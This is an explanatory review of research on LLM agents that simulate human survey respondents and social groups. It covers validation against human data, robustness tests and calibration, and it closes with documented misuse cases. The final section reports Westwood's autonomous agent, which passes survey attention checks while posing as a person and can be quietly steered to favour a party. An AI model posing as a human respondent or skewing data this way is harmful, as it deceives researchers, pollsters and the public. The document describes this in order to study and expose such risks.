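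The study wasn't randomised, and the review figures describe one firm over time, so they can't establish how much of the change AI caused. The firm also paid for AI tools without usage limits and encouraged people to experiment with them, so other firms may see smaller effects. The study does show that a rule requiring review can stay in place while the review itself changes. By April 2026, about a third of changes had no human reviewer, and an AI system had checked most of those.

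The data from He and colleagues don't settle who is responsible for a defect in a change that AI wrote, AI reviewed and a person approved without comment. The developer who opened the pull request is the natural candidate, but that developer may not have read every line either. To find out what its reviewers catch, a firm could borrow the method of the agent experiments, putting known, harmless defects into a test copy of the review queue and counting how many get past people, automated reviewers and the two together.

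## Comparisons with human data: do simulated people behave like people?

Researchers can check simulated people against records of real behaviour. They give agents a survey, an experiment or a game that people have already completed, and compare the results.

In these comparisons, simulated people match real people's average answers to a single question fairly well, and they are fairly good at predicting which experimental treatments have larger effects. They are much worse at reproducing the size of an effect, the differences between people, and what happens when people respond to each other over several rounds.

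### Survey answers and interviews

The first results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 respondents reproduced many of the links between background and voting. Aher and colleagues (2023) reran classic economics and psychology experiments on simulated participants and, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), found both successful replications and systematic distortions. In one distortion, which they called "hyper-accuracy", some models' simulated people answered general-knowledge questions far more accurately than real people do. Developers train models to give correct answers, which probably makes it harder for the models to simulate people who don't know the answers.

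*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 real people, one agent per person. The agents and the people then answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents reproduced their counterparts' answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

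The 85% is the agents' accuracy divided by people's consistency with their own earlier answers, so it is higher than the share of answers the agents got right. For example, if a person gives the same answer to 80% of the questions the second time, and an agent matches 68% of that person's answers, the agent scores 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is fair, because an agent can hardly be expected to match a person better than the person does. But a researcher who used this agent to predict that person's answers would get 68% of them right.

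The interviews also seem necessary. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, point out that agents built from less background information drift from their personas. Researchers therefore have to recruit and interview every person first, so the method saves money only if they reuse the agents for many later questions.

### Published experiments, one hypothesis at a time

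Survey comparisons show whether agents give the same answers as people, while experiments provide a harder test by showing whether agents change their answers when the situation changes. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built the platform HumanStudy-Bench to run this test. They chose 12 published studies from about 100 candidates, rebuilt the tasks and conditions for agents, and ran the original statistical tests on the agents' responses. They scored only the 45 hypotheses that later independent research on people supports. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and agent design.

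One score measures whether agents and people lead to the same conclusion. For each test, Liu and colleagues estimate the probability that an effect exists in the human data, and do the same for the agents' data. In its simplest form the score is:

agreement = P(effect in people) × P(effect in agents) + P(no effect in people) × P(no effect in agents)

If the human data make an effect 95% likely and the agents' data make it 10% likely, agreement is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.14. The full version also accounts for direction, so a strong effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero. A separate score, from −1 to 1, measures whether the effects are the right size.

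The best combination of model and design reached 0.59 on the first score, which means that agents and people could be expected to agree on about 59% of the tests. The best result on size was 0.29. Most of the disagreement was large:

- Where people showed an effect in one direction, 50% of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one.
- Where the direction matched, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

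People tend to prefer a sure option when a choice is worded in terms of gains and a gamble when the same choice is worded in terms of losses. Agents often took the sure option under both wordings. In another study, students thought their peers were more comfortable with drinking on campus than they themselves were. The gap was 1.71 points among real students and typically 0.63 among simulated ones. Several of these experiments are famous, and descriptions of them are almost certainly in the models' training data, which should have made the results easier to reproduce.

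The human effect sizes used as a reference come from the original studies, and later research often found smaller effects. The original wording experiment had an effect of 1.05, while three later estimates were 0.31, 0.52 and 0.97. An agent that matched the later research could therefore lose points. However, agents exaggerated effects more often than they understated them, so smaller reference figures would make many of their errors larger.

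Liu and colleagues also tried describing the participants in more detail. Telling the model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 15. Adding details such as age, gender and occupation raised the average score by 0.034, and then adding a life story made no further difference on average. These life stories weren't interviews with the original participants, which may be why they helped less than the interviews in the study of 1,000 people.

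### Do agents act on their own survey answers?

Survey answers are useful partly because they help predict what people will do later. Mooney and colleagues tested whether the same is true of agents. They first questioned each agent alone, scoring its view on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, from 1 to 5, and also scoring its openness to changing its mind. They then paired the agents for a conversation, and another model rated how much they agreed at the end, again from 1 to 5.

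They derived six predictions from theories of human attitudes and tested them on nine open models. The middle column gives the results for one of the models, Gemma-3-12B.

| Prediction | Result for Gemma-3-12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with similar views agree more | Agreement fell from 3.76 for identical views to 1.90 for opposite ones | 5 of 9 |
| More open pairs agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
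| Instructions to take a firm stance drive opponents further apart | Agreement between opponents rose by 0.20 | 1 of 9 |
| A shared dislike unites a pair as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for shared dislike, 4.8 for shared liking | 0 of 9 |
| The topic doesn't matter if views are identical | Agreement varied by up to 0.71 between topics | 0 of 9 |
| Opposed and closed-minded pairs agree least | Among opposed pairs, the most closed-minded agreed most | 1 of 9 |

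A simulation could therefore start with the right survey answers and still go wrong once the agents begin to talk. Each conversation looks plausible on its own, so the problem appears only when someone compares the conversation with what the agents said beforehand.

But this study tested the agents against theory and did not have real people hold the same conversations. Some of the predictions are doubtful even for people. Two voters who both dislike taxes may well disagree about which ones to cut, and some topics are probably harder to agree on than others. The failures with opposed pairs are more convincing, since Smallville's residents were excessively polite too. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

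### Groups: the first round and the tenth

When agents interact, each responds to what others have done, so small differences from human behaviour can build up. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026), even the interview-based agents of 2024 did worse in economic games than on surveys. The study tested twelve open-weight models in five kinds of experiment for which human results exist.

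| Experiment | What people do | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, ten rounds | Cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds, and less as the game goes on | None of 12 fell in that range, and 3 cooperated less over time |
| Public goods game, four players, ten rounds | Contribute about 50% of their points at first and 15% at the end | 8 of 11 matched the first round, none the last |
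| Dividing a sum of money | Offer 40% if the other player can refuse, and give 28% if not | 1 of 12 matched the offers, none the gifts |
| Asking for 11 to 20 points, with a bonus of 20 for asking exactly one less than the other player | Most often ask for 17 | The closest was the largest Qwen3 model |
| Agreeing on a name, 24 players | Always settle on one, and a determined minority of 21% to 25% can overturn it | 10 of 12 settled, and none of the 7 with a measurable tipping point was in the human range |

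A model's average counted as matching the human average only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within a fixed margin, which was 10 percentage points for the public goods game. Bin Tareaf published the margins about three hours before the first run.

The pattern is clearest in the public goods game. Each player receives 20 points a round and decides how many to put in a common pool, and every point in the pool gives 0.4 points to each of the four players. Each point contributed thus earns the group 1.6 points but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. In human groups, contributions decline over the rounds. But contributions ended higher than they began for seven of the eleven models, the same for three, and lower for only one.

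A simple rule-based model did better than the language models. Its players contribute if others do, and their contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. That rule comes from research on human players of this game, so the comparison somewhat favours the rule-based model. Still, a researcher simulating this particular behaviour would have been better off with the older method.

The models matched human behavior less closely when players could pay to punish each other. This option raised contributions in the human reference experiment. Among the language models, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine cases that could be compared, by up to 53 percentage points, and the models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. Anyone who used one of these four to test whether sanctions would protect a shared resource would have got the direction of the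 effect wrong.

A model can match human behaviour for the wrong reason. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that anyone who rejected an offer received 40 points, which makes it profitable to reject anything lower. Of the twelve models, only the one trained in reasoning set the correct threshold. The largest Qwen3 model rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it applied the human threshold even though this earned it fewer points. It had presumably learned the figure from descriptions of the original experiment.

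Bin Tareaf sums up the results by saying that silicon societies "reproduce where human interactions begin and not how they proceed", and proposes three grades for what such a simulation can support:

- **Exploratory:** The finding appears in at least one model under the standard set-up.
- **Robust:** It also survives changes to the set-up in at least three families of models, and doesn't reverse when the payoffs change.
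- **Transferable:** It also matches the human figure within the margin, and the transcripts fit the mechanism that researchers have found in people.

No finding was transferable, and only the agreement on a name was robust. Even then, the agents reached agreement differently from people. When every agent saw the ten names in the same order, six models settled on a name at the earliest point the test could detect. When each agent saw the names in its own order, most of the six took longer but still settled on the same name, because agents that run on one model, unlike strangers in a laboratory, share a preference for it.

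Bin Tareaf's scale specifies how much evidence each level needs, which the one Zhao and colleagues proposed doesn't. But its lowest grade is very easy to reach, and Bin Tareaf added the grades after publishing the plan for the study.

The human data also come from a narrow group, mostly university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. The models were small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave. Those models may behave more like people, since across the four sizes of Qwen3, choices in the 11-to-20 game came steadily closer to people's as the models grew. But cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma showed no such trend, and even the largest Qwen3 model cooperated in 95% of rounds.

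### How developers check large simulators

Bin Tareaf's groups had at most a few dozen agents. Simulators such as OASIS, which imitates social media platforms, and AgentSociety, which simulates a city, are built for far larger populations. No one can rerun a whole society in a laboratory for comparison, so the simulators' developers compare selected outputs with human data.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes how OASIS's developers compared its output with data from real platforms and tested whether it reproduced known patterns. One test used the herd effect on Reddit, where a first like or dislike on a comment influences later votes. The agents reproduced the effect but followed the first vote more strongly than people do, so an OASIS estimate of the damage fake votes cause would probably be too high. The developers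 also made a looser comparison, arguing that their agents' opinions polarised in a similar way to those of human groups.

AgentSociety's developers compared its output with social statistics and with established surveys, including the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, according to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025). A match with survey answers is evidence about the agents' attitudes, but weaker evidence about whether the simulated city would respond to a new policy as a real one would. Predicting that response is the reason to simulate a city rather than just a panel of respondents.

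Many simulations have had weaker checks than these. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, found in a March 2025 search, in which several language-model agents represent people and interact. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective checks, a figure Zhao and colleagues also cite, and 15 used only subjective checks. As a main method, 14 studies compared the simulation with well-known social patterns, 12 used the judgement of people or a language model, and 12 used human data (some used more than one). Most studies relied on a single run, although results can differ between runs of the same simulation.

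A language model's judgment is particularly weak evidence of realism, since the model may share the simulated people's idea of what is normal. Human judgments aren't much better. Larooij and Törnberg note that untrained people are poor at recognising AI-generated text, and that an experimenter can easily make a simulation score well by having them judge each text alone rather than beside one written by a person.

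Stricter comparisons of messages on simulated social networks found that agents' messages were longer, more polite, more articulate and more respectful than people's. These differences matter a great deal for simulations of online hostility, but much less for simulations of which posts an algorithm shows.

Larooij and Törnberg's main criticism is that many checks are not useful because they don't cover the part of the simulation that the conclusion depends on. For example, many social media simulations test the effect of a recommendation algorithm, but their developers check whether the agents' writing resembles real posts. They would learn more from checking when users react to each other and how those reactions change what the algorithm shows next. In the journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, published online in November 2025, Larooij and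 Törnberg acknowledge that researchers increasingly see the need for validation but still find that many outcome measures have little to do with the mechanisms under study.

### What the successful predictions measure

Proponents can point to results that look much better. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and took the difference in its answers between conditions as the predicted effect.

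In the working-paper version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, so the model can't simply have remembered the results. Testing on unpublished studies guards against memorization much better than any instruction in a prompt.

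Jacy Reese Anthis, who led the 2025 position paper in favour of simulation, argues that such results came from fairly crude methods. In Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico*, he suggests that another year of work could bring substantial improvements, and that social science needs tools that can keep up with a fast-changing society.

These successes are compatible with the failures of simulated groups because the two sets of studies hardly overlap. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies in which agents answer without affecting each other, and the survey experiments are of that type. The two bodies of evidence differ in four respects.

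The prediction study compares average effects across many experiments, and its correlation of 0.85 measures whether larger effects got larger predictions. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. That doesn't matter to a charity choosing between ten versions of an appeal, which needs only the ranking, but a government deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect. Errors in scale don't explain the whole gap between this result and the poor scores on HumanStudy-Bench, because agents there also got the relative sizes of effects wrong. Another likely reason is the choice of experiments. Survey experiments ask people to read something and answer questions, which is close to what language models already do, whereas HumanStudy-Bench includes games and judgement tasks.

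A simulation can match the human average but show far too little variety. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that most of the studies in Wu and colleagues' review that measured variety found less of it among agents than among people. In Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the twelve models each either always cooperated or never did, with no measurable difference between runs. A high correlation between simulated and human average effects can't reveal this problem.

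**Subgroups.** Results for a whole country can hide errors about groups within it. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* reports that a 2025 study of economic field experiments also found models could predict many outcomes but had blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. Mooney and colleagues cite other work in which models "flattened" identity groups, making people within a group too alike. Accurate national averages are therefore weak evidence that a simulation can show how a policy affects a minority.

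The evidence against simulated people is strongest for interaction over time, and this is also where proponents have the least to offer in reply. The successful predictions were of people who each answered alone, so they don't show whether simulated people would behave like real ones in the tenth round of a game. The evidence against them comes from small models, so the question is still open for larger ones.

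Decent evidence supports using a simulation to choose between draft messages for the general public, but very little supports using one to forecast how a community would adapt to a new rule.

### Using human data as a correction

Researchers can also use human records to improve a simulation. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models further on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human responses. This result covers the spread of responses as well as the average, but only for similar types of experiment, and it doesn't test interaction between agents.

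van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated respondents too unreliable to replace people and use them to get more out of a small human sample instead. The basic calculation is:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − predicted answer) for the people asked

Suppose a model predicts that 56% of 10,000 people support a proposal, and researchers ask 500 of them, chosen at random. If the real answers are on average 6 points lower than the predictions for those 500 people, the corrected estimate is 50%. The human answers correct the model's bias, which adding more agents could not do. The 10,000 predictions can make the estimate more precise than the 500 answers alone, but only if they help distinguish supporters from opponents. If the model predicts the same answer for everybody, the corrected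 estimate is the average of the 500 real answers.

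## Tests that change the simulator: does the result survive?

A researcher can learn a good deal about a simulation without collecting new human data by keeping the question fixed, changing a detail of the set-up that shouldn't matter, and running the simulation again. For instance, if a simulated town's willingness to share water changes when the researcher reformats the residents' descriptions from paragraphs to bullet points, the conclusion depends partly on the formatting.

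These tests are better at exposing a bad result than at confirming a good one. A model that tends to agree may do so whatever the wording, so a stable result can still be wrong about people. A stable result can also leave the cause of a pattern unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues made the same criticism of simulations that merely reproduce a pattern.

Researchers also have to decide which details shouldn't matter. In the August 2026 benchmark, Bin Tareaf separated changes in how information is presented from changes in what the agents are told. The first kind shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons and the second in 56 of 111. People also behave differently when a game's instructions mention fairness, so many of those 56 shifts may be legitimate. The other 8 are harder to justify because the agents were given the same information.

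### The wording of the persona

The layout of a persona can change a result even when its meaning stays the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a persona describing a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. They wrote the same persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. With GPT-5.2, pairs given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the paragraph. They ran each version 30 times with different random seeds, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The effect was even larger for Phi-3, one of Bin Tareaf's models, in a game where agents try to settle on a shared name. Agents succeeded in 90% of runs when the persona was written as a sentence and in none when the same persona was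 written as a table.

Other details hardly mattered, and it would have been hard to guess beforehand that the layout of a persona matters so much more than the layout of a memory. When Ye and colleagues changed how agents saw the history of the game, cooperation mostly moved by less than 10 points. They also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. Neither the length of the agents' memory nor how often they were active significantly affected how much they interacted with like-minded agents.

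### The model and its version

Ye and colleagues repeated the persona test on three other models. The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout is harmless.

The same description can also produce different characters in different models. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) compared an agent given the paragraph about John Lin, Smallville's pharmacist, with one given a rewritten version that made him an economics professor and one given no description. All three faced versions of a well-known problem in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme "will save 200 people" and the other "will result in 400 people dying". These outcomes are the same, so any preference comes from the wording.

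Each agent answered 150 times on each of four models. Mistral 7B's answers strongly favored the positive wording with every persona, while Gemma 2 9B's were closer to neutral. Earlier research suggests that training in economics makes people somewhat less susceptible to such wording, so Liu and colleagues expected the professor to be less affected than the pharmacist, and the pharmacist to be closer to the agent with no description. Only GPT-4o Mini's results matched both expectations. With DeepSeek-V3, the professor was more susceptible than the pharmacist. No real economists took part, so these expectations are only a rough standard, but the models' results differ whether or not the expectations are right.

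A newer version of the same model can also change the result. In Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and its successor Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. In the naming game, only the newer version settled on a shared name, and it did so every time. A researcher who uses a commercial model may therefore be unable to repeat a study once the provider withdraws that version.

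### Order and chance

A simulation involves at least two kinds of order: the order in which the prompt lists options and the order in which agents act. Bin Tareaf tested the first by swapping the two actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with every word and payoff unchanged. Cooperation fell by 58 points for Qwen3-14B and 40 points for Llama 3.1.

The claim that the order in which agents speak affects a simulation's results is supported more by argument than by measurement. Li and Tao say scheduling can dominate the results, which is plausible because an agent that speaks last has heard all the others. But they didn't run the same simulation under two schedules to measure the effect.

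The random seed is the number that fixes a program's chance events. In Bin Tareaf's simulations, it determined the order of agents, who met whom and the sampling of their answers. The agents agreed on a name in 27 of 30 runs with Phi-3, and in 27 of 30 with Mistral. Someone who ran either simulation only once, as most published studies do, had a one in ten chance of reporting that the agents did not agree.

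Running many seeds doesn't replace the other tests. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of all 30 runs, but telling it to reason step by step before answering cut its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points.

### Many defensible set-ups, many answers

Psychologists call the freedom to choose among reasonable methods analytic flexibility. It can mislead even honest researchers, since someone who tries a few methods and keeps the one that "works" may believe it was the right method all along. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measures how much of this freedom researchers have when they simulate survey respondents with language models.

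The human data came from 85 people who completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of personal information in the prompt, and whether the questions were asked together or separately.

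The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Their average, 0.21, was close to the human figure, but a researcher normally uses one set-up, not 252. Small changes had large and irregular effects. With GPT-3.5, full personal information and one question per prompt, Cummins changed only the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation (human: 0.26) |
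|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

The small human sample is a fair objection, because it makes the human benchmark uncertain. When Cummins split the 85 people at random into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, close to the simulations' error of 0.26. But the small sample doesn't explain the spread between set-ups, which was just as wide among those run at temperature zero, where chance plays little part.

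Cummins also re-examined Argyle and colleagues' simulation of American survey respondents. In the original study, the simulated pattern of links between backgrounds, attitudes and votes had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins tried 66 set-ups on 500 of the respondents. The 53 that gave enough usable answers produced correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The original result was decent, but a researcher who made other reasonable choices could have reported that the simulation failed.

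No single set-up worked best across the tests, either. The one with GPT-3.5 at a high temperature came closest to the human pattern here but had done poorly on the two questionnaires. Newer models were no better than older ones.

### A worked example with 18 runs

Suppose a council wants to know whether a reminder letter would make more residents pay a fee on time. A researcher simulates the town with and without the letter. There are three ways to write the personas, three models and two speaking orders, which makes 18 set-ups. The invented figures below are the change in on-time payment, in percentage points.

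| Personas | Speaking order | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | Fixed | +12 | +3 | −2 |
| Paragraph | Random | +9 | +2 | −4 |
| Bullet list | Fixed | +7 | +1 | −3 |
| Bullet list | Random | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Table | Fixed | +4 | −1 | −6 |
| Table | Random | +2 | −2 | −8 |

A researcher who ran only the first set-up with Model A would tell the council that the letter raises payment by 12 points. An equally careful researcher who used Model C and table personas could report a fall of 8 points. Across all 18 runs, payment rose in nine, fell in eight and stayed the same in one, and the median change was a rise of half a point.

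Model A produces a rise in all six of its rows. If the researcher had varied the personas and the speaking order but kept Model A, the result would have looked robust. The average over the three models isn't a reliable estimate either, because they aren't a random sample from a population of models that is right on average. The full table supports only the conclusion that the letter's simulated effect depends on the model.

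Trying several set-ups also makes false alarms more likely. If the letter does nothing and each set-up has a 5% chance of showing an effect anyway, the chance that at least one of 18 independent set-ups shows an effect is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The real figure would be lower because set-ups that share a model tend to err together, but still well above 5%.

### When the model has read about the experiment

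A result can survive every change of layout because the model learned it from a textbook. *Comparisons with human data* then make the simulation look better than it is, and the simulation gives no guidance about situations nobody has studied. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term "contamination" for the presence of test material in the training data.

One precaution is to disguise the experiment. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the game that never mentions prisoners and calls the two choices blue and yellow. The payoffs keep the same structure, though, which a model may still recognise. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), six models correctly identified the goal of a simulation in 65.2% of cases, and they recognised classic games most readily.

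A stronger test compares disguised and undisguised versions of the same experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) does this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of real participants go along with them. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt left out the experiment's name, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt included it, often stating the correct answer before giving the group's. Two Llama models rarely or never followed the group in either condition.

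Bose also replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols but kept the structure of the experiment. When told the experiment's name and given an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time with lines and 3.8% with symbols. Its conformity was probably tied to the textbook version. Gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, so its conformity was more general, though it still depended on the name or the persona.

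These experiments have limits. Bose used only one scenario for each version, and the symbols were harder for the Llama models even without a group to mislead them. Naming the experiment may also act as an instruction to conform. New content doesn't rule out learned behaviour. In a test of how wording affects choices, the effect grew from 0.62 to 0.79 when Bose invented the scenario. The model can't have been repeating the published figure, but it may have learned what such experiments are supposed to find.

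Changing a game's payoffs can help show whether a model is recalling how humans play or calculating its best move. In Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, where a responder gets 40 points for rejecting an offer, the two rules disagree only about offers between about 30 and 40 points. Seven of nine models never made such an offer to their own copies, so the test could not distinguish the rules until Bin Tareaf gave every model a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points. Qwen3-8B followed neither rule, accepting 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting.

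A more direct test for memorization is to ask the model for the published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave the model a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked it for the size of the effect. An answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published size counted as a warning. This test also flags lucky guesses, and it misses a model that has memorized only the direction of the effect.

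*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that models know a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but argues that they reason rather than play from memory, because they face new opponents, have distinct styles and explain how they adapt. The new opponents are the best of these arguments. The explanations are weaker evidence, since a model can write a convincing rationale for a choice it made on other grounds. Even if models reason well, they may not behave like people, so researchers need new data from people playing the altered game to tell whether a simulation of it is accurate.

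Few studies have compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review by Anthis and colleagues in which only one of 53 studies did so, the work on survey experiments by Hewitt and colleagues.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can fix the set-up in advance by publishing the model, prompts, settings and measure of success before the first run. This takes little besides time and keeps them from choosing a favourable set-up afterwards. But the published set-up may be a poor one, and they can still run the simulation privately before publishing it.

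**Reporting every run.** Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart that shows the results of all reasonable set-ups from smallest to largest. The main burden is computation, since running each of the council's 18 set-ups with 30 seeds, with and without the letter, takes 1,080 simulations. Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of checking should depend on the claim, with little needed for an exploratory study and the most for a policy recommendation. They say researchers should start with the details most likely to affect their conclusion and list the ones they left untested. Somebody still has to decide which set-ups are reasonable, and a curve that is flat because all the models share a bias will look reassuring.

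A researcher can calibrate a simulation on a human sample by picking the set-up that best matches one half of the sample and then testing it on the other half. Cummins tried this on both datasets. For the 85 people, the best set-up matched the first half almost perfectly (0.169 against 0.165) but failed on the second (−0.02 against 0.357). For the 500 survey respondents, it scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The method therefore seems to need a fairly large sample, and a researcher who has one may not need the simulation. Success on one question also does not carry over to another.

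CoBRA, the tool that Liu and colleagues built after their persona experiment, calibrates agents on classic experiments instead. For example, the researcher sets how susceptible an agent should be to wording, and the software adjusts the agent until its answers show that level. Agents then behave more consistently across models. However, the researcher has to know the right level beforehand, and the classic experiments are probably in the models' training data.

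Some uses of simulated people avoid the problem because they don't need accurate answers. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, have 50 simulated respondents work through a draft questionnaire and look for differences in how they understand it, so that researchers can improve it before real people answer it. One question was about how often people had encountered content made with AI. Some simulated respondents answered "rarely" because they doubted that they could recognise it, so the question mixed exposure with skill at detection. Disagreement between personas is useful for this purpose, and the researcher can judge whether the ambiguity is real by rereading the question. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful.

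## Cases of misuse: synthetic people passed off as real or used against them

A researcher who tests a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents knows that no real person answered it. Harm usually starts when someone else, such as the reader of a poll, a buyer of survey data or a member of an online forum, mistakes simulated people for real ones.

Simulated polls and one undisclosed experiment on a forum are well documented. Automated survey-takers clearly work in tests, but estimates of how many there are in real surveys vary widely. Coordinated swarms of AI accounts are still mostly a forecast.

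### A poll that asked nobody

In March 2026 Heartland Forward, a policy organisation in Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve the US maternal mortality rate within five years. In its press release, Heartland Forward (2026) announced a "rare and powerful national consensus" for more federal funding, longer Medicaid coverage and paid leave. The figures behind this claim came from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI agents.

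Heartland Forward's results sheet, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), looks like an ordinary poll's, with "respondents" and percentages to one decimal place. It puts support for federal funding at 78.8% and lists nearly 60% of respondents as reporting that they, or someone close to them, had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. A model could estimate either figure, but agents have no experience of pregnancy to report. The press release described the complications figure as something that "Americans report".

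Heartland Forward did disclose the method. Its press release describes a "simulation-based polling methodology" near the end, and the results sheet explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals built from real data. The sheet also claims that the approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to factors such as bias, but the comparisons with human data contradict this.

The disclosure didn't prevent a misunderstanding. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported Aaru's findings as showing that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Axios has since updated the story to identify Aaru as an AI simulation firm, according to an editor's note.

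All three documents are first-hand, so the facts of the case are well supported. The documents don't show that anyone meant to deceive, or that the figures were wrong, since a poll of real people might have produced similar ones.

In a second case, the pollster Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" an online sample of 373 real people with 114 AI agents, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* (2026). Almost a quarter of the combined sample was synthetic. If an analyst treats all 487 as people, the usual margin of error falls from about 5.1 points to 4.4, although no more people were interviewed. Even Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, didn't think this approach was particularly defensible.

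Warner defends the technology by arguing that simulations and polls are different tools and that neither should be expected to replace the other. Aaru's founders have made bolder claims, and one of them predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. The day before that year's election, their model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four states.

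Simulated polls can also distort other people's estimates of public opinion. FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls, explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that averaging works because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. Simulations tend to draw on the same texts, assumptions and earlier polls, so their errors are correlated. FiftyPlusOne warns that if simulations learn from polls and polls contain simulated answers, both could stop reflecting what the public actually thinks.

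### A respondent built to pass as a person

A pollster can also publish synthetic answers without knowing it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that completes online surveys on its own. One part of the software reads each page and enters the answers at a human pace. The other is a language model with a randomly drawn persona and a memory of its earlier answers, which helps it stay consistent. For example, an 88-year-old persona reported having had three children and spending no time at children's sports events because hers were grown up.

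Survey companies catch careless people and simple bots with attention checks, which are questions that are easy for anyone who reads them. Westwood gave the agent 20 such questions 300 times each, and it made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that most people can't do but a language model can, such as writing a program in an old computer language.

The agent did not imitate people perfectly. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which is unrealistically high for the public, and it never agreed with two statements on a scale that measures a taste for chaos. But a single completed questionnaire only has to look reasonable to a researcher, and the agent's questionnaires did.

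Westwood then added a short instruction telling the agent to favour a party but still report its own party membership accurately. With a pro-Republican instruction, the Republican share for the 2028 presidential election rose from 38.3% to 97.3%, while the agents' reported party membership hardly changed. A sample made up entirely of such answers would look absurd, so the realistic danger is a few of them among many genuine ones. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led. For example, a one-point lead among 1,599 people is about 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it.

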